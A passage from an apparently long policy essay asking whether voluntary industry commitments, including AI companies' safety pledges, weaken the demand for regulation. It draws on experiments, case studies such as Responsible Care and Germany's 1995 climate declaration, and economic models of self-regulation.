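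The true effects also appeared to differ between studies by about a third of a standard deviation, which is far more than the average effect. Spillover onto behaviour was about +0.11 when people received a reason for the first change and −0.10 when they did not. Appeals to doing the right thing had better side effects than appeals to saving money or improving one's health. If the same holds for engineers, a code that explains its purpose would be safer than one that only offers a bonus for compliance.

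The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than its reputation suggests. Early pooled estimates put the effect at about 0.3 standard deviations, but published studies had reported larger effects than unpublished ones. One correction for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.18, and another to roughly zero. Rotella, Jung and colleagues offer a possible reason for the inconsistency in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*. Across 115 experiments, they found an effect of 0.65 when other people were watching and only 0.13 when nobody was. After correcting for publication bias, they still found moderate evidence of licensing when others were watching.

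If moral licensing occurs among AI researchers, it is more likely among those who sign public pledges than among those who quietly turn down a project, because only the pledge has an audience. But the experiments measured whether people went on to behave less morally, and an engineer who loses interest in regulation may not see that as a moral lapse.

### Choosing a measure and reading about one

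The best explanation for the conflicting results is that a nudge makes a tax seem less necessary only to people who expect the nudge to go ahead. In the carbon tax experiments, people could introduce the green default themselves, so they had an alternative to the tax. In the experiments in Iran and Australia, people read about and judged a series of measures, then said which policies they supported. Their answers would not put any of the measures into effect, and they could support as many policies as they liked.

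Question order matters too, but it can't explain the difference by itself. Support for a carbon tax fell when people considered the nudge first, but support for systemic policies did not fall in Iran and Australia, where the individual measures also came first.

Order may matter more when people have to think of policies themselves. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues asked participants to propose ideas before judging who was responsible for the problem. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that this led people to propose something like what they had just read. Ghasemi and colleagues did not ask their own participants to propose ideas, so their experiments do not rule out an effect on which ideas people think of.

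Differences in initial support are a less convincing explanation. Support for climate policy was high in Iran and Australia, and people with settled views may be harder to move. But in the larger repeat of the first carbon tax experiment, the nudge lowered support by about the same amount whether or not a reminder of the tax's cost had already made the tax unpopular. This is also some evidence against the idea that crowding out depends on an obvious personal cost. But the estimates were uncertain, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

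Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less likely than Americans or Japanese people to think one measure must come at the expense of another. That could be part of the reason, but Lacroix found no drop in Americans' willingness to act collectively either.

If choice is what matters, the null results are less reassuring about crowding out among legislators than among the public. A newspaper reader who learns about an AI company's safety promise is in much the same position as Ghasemi's participants. A legislator who is considering a bill when the industry offers voluntary action is closer to the people in the carbon tax experiments, because accepting the offer can mean dropping the bill.

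### The case for combining individual and systemic measures

Chater and Loewenstein's 2022 article attracted 33 published commentaries. Some of the objections are older than the article. The philosophers Michael Brownstein, Daniel Kelly and Alex Madva had already criticised the habit of setting individual action against structural reform in debates about climate change. They see the two as interdependent because companies and politicians learn what the public wants from what people buy, and what people do in view of their neighbours helps to establish what is normal.

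The Australian data do not refute this argument. People who changed their habits did not become more political, but the signal is supposed to work on other people, and the survey compared each person's answers with their own a year earlier. Ghasemi and colleagues add that people often underestimate how willing others are to act, so visible action could correct the mistake. A pledge by AI researchers might work the same way if legislators learned from it that people inside the industry would accept limits. For that purpose, it would not matter whether signing changed the signatories' own views.

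Michael Hallsworth, a behavioural scientist at the Behavioural Insights Team (the Nudge Unit's official name), is among those who stress that systemic measures need individuals to trust and act on them. This applies to AI laws too, since an incident-reporting rule achieves little if engineers don't notice incidents or keep quiet about them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* made nudging popular, take a similar view. Ghasemi and colleagues cite them among the many who think cutting emissions will require both better individual decisions and changes to the surroundings in which people decide.

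These are good reasons to want both kinds of measure, but they don't show that people who get the easy one will then demand the hard one. Chater and Loewenstein can accept nearly all of them, and in their 2023 reply they argued that behavioural scientists should help build support for systemic reforms that powerful interests oppose. Both sides could support an individual-level measure designed to make a law more acceptable.

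Critics also object to the distinction itself, because many policies have elements of both kinds. Ghasemi and colleagues regard none of the proposed criteria as definitive. Chater and Loewenstein reply that the answer depends on whose game is under discussion. SB 53 changed the rules for the AI industry because developers must now publish a framework, even though they write it themselves. Some policies are hard to classify, but the distinction can still separate a promise from a legal duty.

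Brownstein, Kelly and Madva raise the more troubling objection that presenting individual and systemic measures as rivals might make people see them as rivals. Most participants in Iran and Australia saw little conflict between the two. If experts keep telling such people that recycling is a distraction from policy, some may conclude that they have to choose. None of the experiments described above tested this, so it remains a conjecture. If it is right, warning that AI ethics codes are a distraction could reduce support for either the codes or AI safety laws.

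The remaining disagreement is mostly about politics. The critics describe what individual measures can do when someone designs them to help a larger reform. Chater and Loewenstein worry about what happens when an industry that opposes the reform decides which measures get publicity, and surveys of people's recycling habits provide little evidence about that. Ghasemi and colleagues accept part of this worry. They think that presenting individual measures as substitutes for systemic policy, or exaggerating what they achieve, could crowd out support for such policy.

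## Do companies' voluntary programmes weaken the demand for regulation?

An AI company's safety commitment is less like a nudge than like a voluntary environmental programme, in which firms promise to pollute less than the law allows. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments that tested whether such programmes weaken the demand for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. In all three groups, support for a strict rule fell when an entire industry had adopted a milder programme of its own.

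The researchers, all at Stanford University, suspected that some firms adopt voluntary programmes to forestall regulation. In an article for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra cites evidence that shoppers care about price but little about corporate responsibility. A firm that does more than the law requires may therefore be trying to impress citizens, activists and politicians instead.

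### Half an industry, or all of it

The experiments covered six environmental issues. On each, people rated their support for a government regulation from 0 to 100. The researchers compared support when the industry had no programme with support when half or all of its firms had joined one. A "shallow" programme required little of its members and a "deep" one more, but the regulation would have required more than either. The activists were affiliates of Audubon, the American bird conservation society.

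| Group | Support with no programme | Fall when all firms join a shallow programme | Fall when all firms join a deep programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 14 | 20 |
| Public | 50 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Officials | 39 | 9 | 11 |

Support barely changed when only half of the firms had joined. A programme's depth mattered much less than participation. Replacing a shallow programme with a deep one lowered support by another six points among the activists, two among the officials and at most one among the public. A firm that wants to weaken the demand for a law can therefore get most of the effect with a shallow programme, as long as its competitors join too.

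In a follow-up with officials, the researchers tested four levels of participation. Support for regulation fell by 1 point when 55% of firms had joined, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. The last 5% of firms to join reduced support more than the previous 20% did. Officials apparently see even a few holdouts as a reason for a law. That is sensible, because a voluntary programme cannot constrain firms that stay outside it, and those may be the worst polluters.

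The follow-up also suggests that the effect grows gradually before it jumps. In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all companies joined. In the published article, they say only that it was strongest when all companies joined.

Participants in these experiments knew what share of the industry had joined, but real announcements seldom include that figure. The White House's voluntary AI accord of September 2026, for example, has six signatories, which a reader could take for the whole industry or a small part of it.

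The voluntary programme lowered support for regulation on five of the six issues, but not on wind turbines. With one exception among so few issues, it is risky to assume that AI would follow the majority.

### Combining the three groups

Activists, voters and officials don't have equal influence over every law. Malhotra and colleagues combine their answers in a weighted average, in which the weights stand for each group's influence and add up to 1:

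overall support = (a × activists' support) + (p × public support) + (o × officials' support)

If the groups have equal influence, each weight is one third. Taking 10.5 as the public's fall, a deep programme lowers overall support by (20 + 10.5 + 11) / 3, or about 14 points, and a shallow one lowers it by (14 + 10.5 + 9) / 3, or about 11. The researchers put overall support at about 54 without a programme, so it falls to about 40 with a deep programme and about 43 with a shallow one. (The rounded figures in the table give a starting average nearer 53, but the same falls.)

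Weighting the groups differently changes the result but can't remove the effect, since support fell by at least nine points in every group. If only officials counted, a deep programme would lower support from 39 to 28. If only activists counted, it would lower support from 69 to 49, a larger fall that still leaves support at about the public's starting level. These figures are average ratings, not vote shares, so a fall from 54 to 40 does not mean that a majority has become a minority.

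### What people were responding to

The previous section suggested that an easy measure undermines a more demanding one mainly when people can choose the easy one themselves. These results complicate that, because participants couldn't introduce the voluntary programme and only read about it, much like the Iranians and Australians in Ghasemi's experiments, whose support for climate policy held steady. The difference is most likely that a programme every firm has joined looks like something already under way, whereas a list of lifestyle changes is only a set of suggestions. If so, people who read that all the leading AI companies have made a safety promise might well lose some interest in a law, and the null results from climate surveys are less reassuring about the public than they seemed.

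As with the carbon tax, part of the drop could reflect good reasoning, since a law has less left to achieve when every firm cuts its pollution. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) cites research suggesting that society can gain from this crowding out, because self-regulation avoids some of the costs of making and applying rules. But the gain depends on the firms being sincere, and it may be smaller than what a law would have achieved.

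The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants had no track record to consult. In a real dispute, campaigners would bring up the same companies' broken promises. That could restore much of the lost support, as being candid about the nudge did for the carbon tax.

Asking each person about several issues is another weakness, because people could notice that the details of the industry's programme kept changing, guess that these were supposed to matter, and adjust their answers. Still, a programme that included half of the firms had almost no effect on support for regulation, so people did not simply lower their support whenever a programme was mentioned and seem to have considered whether it would work.

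### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The chemical industry ran a voluntary programme long enough for researchers to check whether its members kept their promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that this and other accidents damaged the industry's reputation in the United States, where the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole, so one company's accident also hurt the reputation of more careful companies.

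In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Firms had to work on reducing waste, but each set its own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and a decade later it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

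The association had political reasons to adopt Responsible Care. According to King and Lenox, it formed in 1872 to protect firms from harmful regulation and was still strongly committed to preventing outside intervention. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* cites a researcher who went through the association's previously confidential documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

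All of the association's members took part, but most firms in the industry were not members. Of the roughly 1,500 firms that King and Lenox studied, only 130 belonged in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies that together made more than half of the industry's output but owned only about a third of the plants. A trade body can therefore truthfully announce that every member has signed up, which sounds like the full participation that had the largest effect in the experiments, even when most firms in the industry have not.

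#### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories above a certain size must report their emissions of several hundred chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the amount a company may spill before it has to notify the authorities. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant on how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

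Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. They may have wanted help improving, or a way to hide their poor records. King and Lenox describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making firms look alike, so outsiders struggle to identify the bad ones.

Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. In a stricter model that compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but its estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that Responsible Care made its members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better.

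The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that the programme helped by turning public attention to the firms that had not joined.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms decide for themselves whether to join. A firm that expects to struggle with its pollution might join for advice, which would make the programme look useless even if it helped. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That gives the whole company more reason to join Responsible Care, so Dow's plant in Louisiana is more likely to be in the programme even though it faces no local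 pressure. If such plants then pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the difference can be attributed to the programme.

In a working version of their study, which followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in members' pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9% on this measure, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. Their final estimate of the increase was about 15%. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much easier to clean up another owned by the same firm, and this may not always be true. Both research teams also had to use the number of employees as a rough stand-in for a plant's output. But they used different methods, and neither found that the programme reduced its members' pollution.

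#### What happened to the law

None of this shows that Responsible Care prevented a law. In 1990, a year after the programme's launch, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require much stricter controls on hazardous air pollutants, many of which come from chemical plants. The industry might have faced even more regulation without the programme, but we can't observe what would have happened in that case.

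Finding codes and laws in the same industries would not settle whether codes weaken the demand for regulation, because public distrust produces both. In a chapter for the National Academies, Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Legislators are also most likely to regulate those industries. A code could therefore delay a law even in an industry that ends up with both.

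Responsible Care does help show whether people are right to relax when an industry makes a promise. Participants in the Stanford experiments reduced their support for regulation by almost as much for a shallow programme as for a deep one. If people had responded to Responsible Care in the same way, they would have given up part of a law in return for a programme that did not reduce its members' pollution. Outsiders could discover this failure only because another law forced factories to report their emissions. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. AI has no unit of harm equivalent to a pound of arsenic emitted, and a researcher who wanted to know whether the signatories of a safety pledge were safer than other developers would struggle to find comparable figures.

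Self-regulation has worked better when a regulator has backed it. The American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could report bad plants to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary codes may need penalties from well-informed outsiders, though they point out that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition. Responsible Care began requiring all participants to get independent certification in 2005, some 16 years after its launch, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

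### The 33/50 programme and inspections

A voluntary programme can also influence how strictly officials apply existing laws. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Of the roughly 10,000 companies it eventually invited, 1,294 joined. They had to file a plan, but nobody could enforce it, and Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* described firms as "free to renege".

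The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that a company would get no extra scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, doubted this because the agency had little else to offer. It had promised public recognition, but even a researcher had trouble getting the participants' names. Innes and Sam collected data on 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 facilities and looked at inspections under the Clean Air Act before and after the programme began.

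In 1989–91, inspectors visited 32% of participants' facilities in an average year, compared with 25% of other firms' facilities. In 1992–95 the figures were 30% and 28%. This narrowing of the gap from 7 percentage points to 2 is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is small, and the average number of inspections per facility, which counts repeat visits, rose by the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam think the raw figures understate how much regulators rewarded participants, because participants were much larger firms and the Clinton administration's inspectors were concentrating on large firms anyway. After a more detailed analysis, they concluded that regulators did reward participants with less scrutiny and that firms joined partly because they expected this.

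Firms that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 had the most to gain from joining, and were about 12 percentage points more likely to join than similar firms that had not. About half of the firms in the sample joined. Firms were also more likely to join if their plants were in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, had more members per head. Innes and Sam take this as some support for the idea that firms volunteer to head off stricter rules, because campaigners have the best chance of winning such rules in those states.

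Regulators may have got lower pollution in return. Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59% among participants and 43% among other firms. In Innes and Sam's sample, participants had cut releases by less than other firms before the programme began (18.5% since 1988, compared with 35.5%), which counts against critics' suspicion that firms joined because they were already close to the goal. Innes and Sam conclude that the programme reduced pollution, but the wider evidence is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or worse. One of the sceptical studies found that the apparent benefit of 33/50 disappeared after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms.

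If the programme did cut pollution, a few missed inspections may have been worthwhile, because inspectors could spend the time on firms that had made no commitments. If it did not, participants received lighter treatment for a plan that nobody could enforce. Participants were also the bigger polluters, releasing on average almost eight times as much of the 17 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, as non-participants.

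The EPA both ran the voluntary programme and helped to enforce the law, so it could reward firms for joining by enforcing the law less strictly. This did not require Congress to repeal anything or voters to change their minds. A government body that collects AI companies' voluntary commitments and later has to investigate those companies would face the same temptation. A survey of public support for AI laws would not detect this kind of leniency.

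### The German climate declaration of 1995

In Germany, business and government openly discussed accepting voluntary commitments in place of laws. German industry had been offering for several years to cut its carbon dioxide emissions voluntarily. Kohlhaas and Praetorius note in *Selbstverpflichtungen und Klimaschutz* that industry repeatedly presented this offer as an alternative to two planned government measures, a tax on carbon and energy and a waste heat ordinance that would have made companies use the heat from their plants.

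The European Environment Agency's case study *Germany* follows the negotiations, which began around 1990 and soon stalled. In December 1994, months before an international climate conference in Berlin, the government wanted something to present and threatened to introduce both the ordinance and the tax. In March 1995, 15 business associations published a declaration promising to reduce their emissions by up to 20% by 2005. Companies joined mainly to prevent the ordinance and the tax. Some associations had held back because they feared the government would impose the tax even if they joined.

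The government shelved the ordinance, as agreed. Fischedick, Kristóf and colleagues (1995) called this the "political price" of the declaration in *Erklärung der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Klimavorsorge*, a critique for the Wuppertal Institute, an environmental research centre. The tax did not go ahead at that time either.

The promise was weaker than it sounded, because most associations offered to reduce emissions per unit of output, so their total emissions could stay the same if output grew. A steelmaker that emits 20% less per tonne but makes 25% more steel emits as much as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The government's own target was to cut the country's total emissions by at least 25%. Industry also benefited from German reunification, since closing and modernising eastern factories had already reduced emissions sharply. Industry faced no penalties for missing the targets, and the European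 Environment Agency describes the declaration as a gentlemen's agreement, backed only by public pressure.

Critics immediately objected to German industry's voluntary pledge to reduce CO2 emissions. Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing (1995), three economists at the German Institute for Economic Research, warned in *"Selbstverpflichtung" der Wirtschaft zur CO2-Reduktion* that giving up binding measures in exchange for inadequate pledges would signal that the government no longer meant to reach its own target. The criticism had some effect, and in 1996 the industry associations issued a revised declaration, with an outside research institute to monitor progress, a later base year and four more associations. Even then, only 12 of the 19 sectors promised to reduce their total emissions, according to a paper printed by the German parliament.

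The critics got a better promise, but they did not bring back the ordinance or the tax. German officials still preferred the declaration, despite public warnings that it might achieve little, because industry was already complaining about energy costs and the special tax to pay for reunification, and the government needed a result in time for the Berlin conference.

How much regulation Germany gave up depends on whether the government would have carried out its threat to impose a carbon and energy tax. Economists' formal models of such bargains centre on the same question. If ministers were ready to impose the tax, Germany gave up a binding measure in exchange for the declaration. But the tax had been under negotiation for about ten years without result, and the government raised the threat only when it needed the associations to sign, so it may have been bluffing. In that case the declaration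 displaced little, and Germany got a weak promise where it would otherwise have had nothing.

The ordinance seems the clearer loss, because researchers at the time described it as what was given up in exchange for the declaration. Germany did introduce an ecological tax on fuel and electricity in 1999, after a change of government, so if the declaration delayed an energy tax, the delay was about four years.

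## When does a voluntary promise take the place of a law?

German industry signed the 1995 climate declaration mainly to avoid an ordinance and a tax. Economists have modelled such bargains since the 1990s, mostly about pollution. In their models, companies restrain themselves when that costs less than the law they expect, and citizens stop campaigning when what they could still win is not worth the effort. A promise can therefore take the place of a law even if everyone knows how little the promise is worth, and the public is sometimes better off as a result.

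### The price of avoiding a law

Segerson and Miceli studied agreements between regulators and polluters who know that a law may follow if they fail to agree, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). With a single firm, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. A firm that faces a 40% chance of a law costing 100 would pay up to 40 to avoid that risk, and the regulator may accept a weaker standard in return for certainty. The more likely the law is, the more pollution the firm generally agrees to cut.

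A promise a company makes on its own is riskier for the company, because the legislature can still pass the law. In a simplified example with invented figures, a law would cost companies 100 and benefit the public by 200, and it has a 40% chance of passing. The companies can adopt a voluntary programme that costs 25 and cuts that chance to 10%. If the law passes anyway, they pay its full cost on top of the 25, and the public gets the law's benefits instead of the programme's.

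Without the programme, the companies' expected cost is 0.4 × 100 = 40. With it, the expected cost is 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 35, so they adopt it. Call the programme's cost c, the law's cost C, and the chance of the law p₀ without the programme and p₁ with it. Companies adopt the programme if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × C

which here means 25 < 30.

The public's expected benefit without the programme is 0.4 × 200 = 80. If the programme is worth 60 to the public, the expected benefit falls to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 74. If it is worth 80, the expected benefit rises to 92. With b for the programme's benefit and B for the law's, the public gains if

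b > (p₀ − p₁) × B / (1 − p₁)

which puts the break-even value at about 67.

The companies' inequality leaves out the programme's benefit to the public, so they would adopt a worthless programme just as readily if it reduced the chance of a law by as much. A code of ethics for engineers might cost a company almost nothing, so it would be worth adopting even if it made a law only slightly less likely. If the code cost 1, it would pay for itself by cutting the chance of a law by slightly more than one percentage point. But a small benefit would be enough to compensate the public. If the chance fell from 40% to 39%, a code worth a little over 3 would leave the public no worse off.

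### Campaigners who stay at home

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how a promise could make a law less likely even if no one is fooled. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut, and consumers then decide whether to campaign for stricter rules. Campaigning takes effort, since people have to learn how the problem affects them, find others who agree and settle on a demand. The companies can cut just enough pollution that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

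Companies cut pollution voluntarily to prevent a campaign only when the cost of campaigning is moderate. If it is very high, nobody will campaign and the companies need not do anything. If it is very low, companies may have to cut pollution so much to keep consumers from campaigning that they would rather fight. Maxwell and colleagues therefore question whether governments should subsidise citizens' campaigns. If campaigning became too easy, companies might stop acting voluntarily, and both sides could end up worse off.

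Consumers who choose not to campaign are better off in this model, despite the fall from 80 to 74 in the example, because the example left out the cost of the campaign. Suppose a campaign costs 50 and raises the law's chance of passing from 10% to 40%. Without a programme, the campaign adds 0.3 × 200 = 60 to the expected benefit, so it is worth running and leaves the public with 80 − 50 = 30. With a programme worth 60, the law would add only 140, so the campaign would add 0.3 × 140 = 42, which is less than it costs. The public therefore does not campaign, and its expected benefit is 74.

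This result holds only under several conditions. A promise must not make a later campaign less likely to succeed, or consumers might decide against campaigning only because they can no longer win. Consumers must also judge the promise correctly. If they believe in a worthless programme, they end up with 20 instead of 30. Maxwell and colleagues also treat the promise as binding, as it would be if a company had built cleaner equipment into its factories. An AI company, however, could withdraw a safety promise after the campaigners had disbanded.

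Officials can also lose interest in passing a law. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) model a regulator who must work to get a law through the legislature. Once a company has cut some of its pollution, the law would achieve less, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law becomes less likely. The public still gains if a law is the regulator's only tool, because the regulator could have tried as hard as before, with the company's promise to fall back on if the bill failed.

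A company's early promise harms the public if the regulator tries to negotiate an agreement before turning to the legislature, as the German government did. The company agrees to terms only because it faces the threat of a law, and its promise weakens that threat. In the model, the company makes such a promise only when the regulator is a tough negotiator, and only because the promise will get it a weaker agreement. These results hold only if the regulator can affect whether a law passes. If the regulator can affect only how strict the law is, promises make no difference to the public's welfare.

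A weak agreement may be better than the law that would replace it. Glachant (2004) considered agreements that companies make under the threat of a law, when they can break the agreement and can also lobby to weaken the law. Such agreements never achieved the best level of pollution control, but in some cases they did better than the law.

### When the threat fades

If the law becomes less likely for some other reason, such as an election, companies have less reason to promise anything. Suppose the chance of a law in the example falls from 40% to 20%. A programme that cuts the chance to 10% now saves the companies only 10, so they will not spend 25 on it. If they had already adopted the programme, they would have a reason to drop it if they could. The public could then lose the promise soon after the law became less likely.

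The relationship is not always this simple, however. In Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, a stronger threat sometimes leads companies to do less. The smallest promise that keeps campaigners at home, as a share of what the law would require, is

v = 1 − k/q

where k is the cost of a campaign, as a share of what the full law is worth to the campaigners, and q is the chance that the law passes if they campaign. The cost to industry rises with the square of v, so the last steps towards the legal standard are the most expensive. The table applies this formula with k set at 0.1 and the cost of the full law set at 100.

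| Chance of the law if people campaign | Promise needed to stop the campaign | Cost of the promise | Expected cost of fighting | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 | 0 (nobody campaigns) | Does nothing |
| 15% | 33% of the legal standard | 11 | 15 | Promises |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Does nothing and takes its chances |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Promises |

A small promise from industry is enough to discourage campaigners when a law is unlikely to pass. If the law has an even chance, campaigners would demand so much that industry prefers to risk the law passing. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue could see a burst of voluntary action early on, then a quiet period, then a second burst as a law approaches. An early promise from AI companies is therefore poor evidence that a law was close.

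The presence of a voluntary promise where there is no law does not show that the promise displaced a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) treats voluntary programmes as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. In that case, the opposition explains both the weak programme and the lack of a tax.

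When several companies could avoid a law by acting voluntarily, each would like the others to pay for it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms will still join an effort to meet an industry-wide target while others stay out. But in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, a half-subscribed programme barely reduced support for regulation among officials and voters. If they respond the same way outside the experiments, the firms that join could pay for the programme and still face the law.

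### Promises that make a law more likely

Voluntary action can also help a law pass. Legislators who do not know what a standard would cost may hold back for fear of ruining an industry, but a company that already meets the standard shows them that it is affordable. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) works out when a company would do this on purpose.

In his model, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner one that costs more, and the first firm is better at using the clean one. The government does not know whether the clean technology is cheap enough to be worth requiring, and given its current beliefs, it would not require it. The first firm wants a requirement because it would burden the rival more. Telling the government that the clean technology is cheap would not be persuasive, since the firm would say so whether or not it was true. Adopting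 the technology before it is required is more convincing, because a firm with high costs would lose more money by doing so.

The first firm can profit from the law even though its costs go up. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the law raises the first firm's profit by 27% and cuts the rival's by 86%, even when the clean technology is expensive. With that much to gain, a firm that cares enough about later profits will sometimes adopt the technology even when it is expensive. The government may then pass a law that costs society more than it is worth.

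Denicolò gives the example of California, which in 1992 introduced stricter petrol standards that were expected to make refining much more expensive. The industry's association fought them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Denicolò accepts that the conditions for this strategy are restrictive, and uses it to explain different cases from those that forestalling explains.

A company's response to an actual bill helps to separate the two motives. A company that wants to forestall a law would want the bill to fail, whereas a company like Arco may lobby for it. The kind of promise also matters, because a company reveals something about cost only by doing something expensive where legislators can see it. An AI company that delays a product to finish safety tests reveals more about what testing costs than one that signs a statement of principles. A pledge by individual engineers may show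 that they would accept limits, but it reveals little about what those limits would cost their employer. A rule that the richest developer can afford may be too expensive for its smaller rivals, which could be part of the rule's appeal to that developer.

### Pledges with penalties in an AI race

Most of these models concern pollution, and few allow for companies that break their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges that AI developers can break, though others can punish them for it. It uses an evolutionary game, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more, so successful strategies spread.

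Two developers race to dominate a market. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. But a developer who skipped the precautions has a probability d of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

Because the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, two unsafe developers earn about s × (1 − d) times as much per unit of time as two safe ones, so they do better if d is below 1 − 1/s. At higher risks, both would be better off playing safe, but unsafe development still spreads if d is below 1 − 1/(3s), because a safe developer loses the race to an unsafe rival. If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

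A sanction slows the offender down. Either the rival imposes it, and loses some speed in the process, or an outside institution does. Under blanket regulation, every unsafe developer faces the sanction. Under the pledge system, a pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and only a developer who then breaks it faces the sanction. Han and colleagues let five strategies compete:

- Pledge, play safe if the other developer also pledges and unsafe if not, but never punish.
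- Refuse to pledge, but always play safe.
- Pledge, then cheat by playing unsafe.
- Refuse to pledge and openly play unsafe.
- Pledge, play safe if the other developer also pledges and unsafe if not, and punish cheats.

The last strategy disappears when an institution does the punishing. The table shows the results for developers who go 50% faster by skipping precautions.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers | No sanctions | Blanket sanctions | Pledges with sanctions |
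|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Too much safety if sanctions are cheap and strong | Mostly unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Mostly unsafe | Much unsafe development, especially at lower risks, if punishing is costly | Safer |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Pledges do better than blanket sanctions in two situations. When the risk is low, developers can decline to pledge and take risks worth taking. When the risk is moderate and punishing a rival is costly, pledges produce more safety. Developers who pledge play safe with one another but match the speed of anyone who refuses, so refusing gives no head start. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where developers who pledge play safe whatever the other does. The system is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the risk in advance, and regulators of a new technology seldom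 do.

The problem is that the model leaves out harm to the public. In a disaster, only the unsafe developer loses anything, namely its winnings, so "too much safety" means too much for the developers. If a disaster also did damage to the public worth nine times the prize, the first threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. In most of the low-risk region, where blanket sanctions looked excessive, precautions would then be better for society, but the pledge system would let developers opt out of them.

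The model also has only two developers. In the team's earlier work with more developers, the main conclusions held, but the region where developers choose safety without any sanctions disappeared as their number grew. The assumption that developers learn by imitation is also questionable, because they need many races to find out which strategies work, and a race to dominate AI might happen only once.

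The game Han and colleagues model also has no legislature. Somebody already has the power to punish broken pledges, so a pledge cannot delay the law that would create that power. Han and colleagues say the penalties are essential, and they describe their proposal as a voluntary form of "hard law", probably enforced by an international institution. Their results support giving pledges legal force, but do not support pledges without penalties, such as the 2018 promise not to build autonomous weapons.

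## What followed when scientists wrote rules for themselves?

In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments. Nobody could punish a scientist who carried on, so Han and colleagues' model of pledges gives little reason to expect that a promise to stop would hold. But within two years the US government had made similar restrictions a condition of research grants. Congress then considered a dozen bills that would have bound everyone else, and passed none.

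### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

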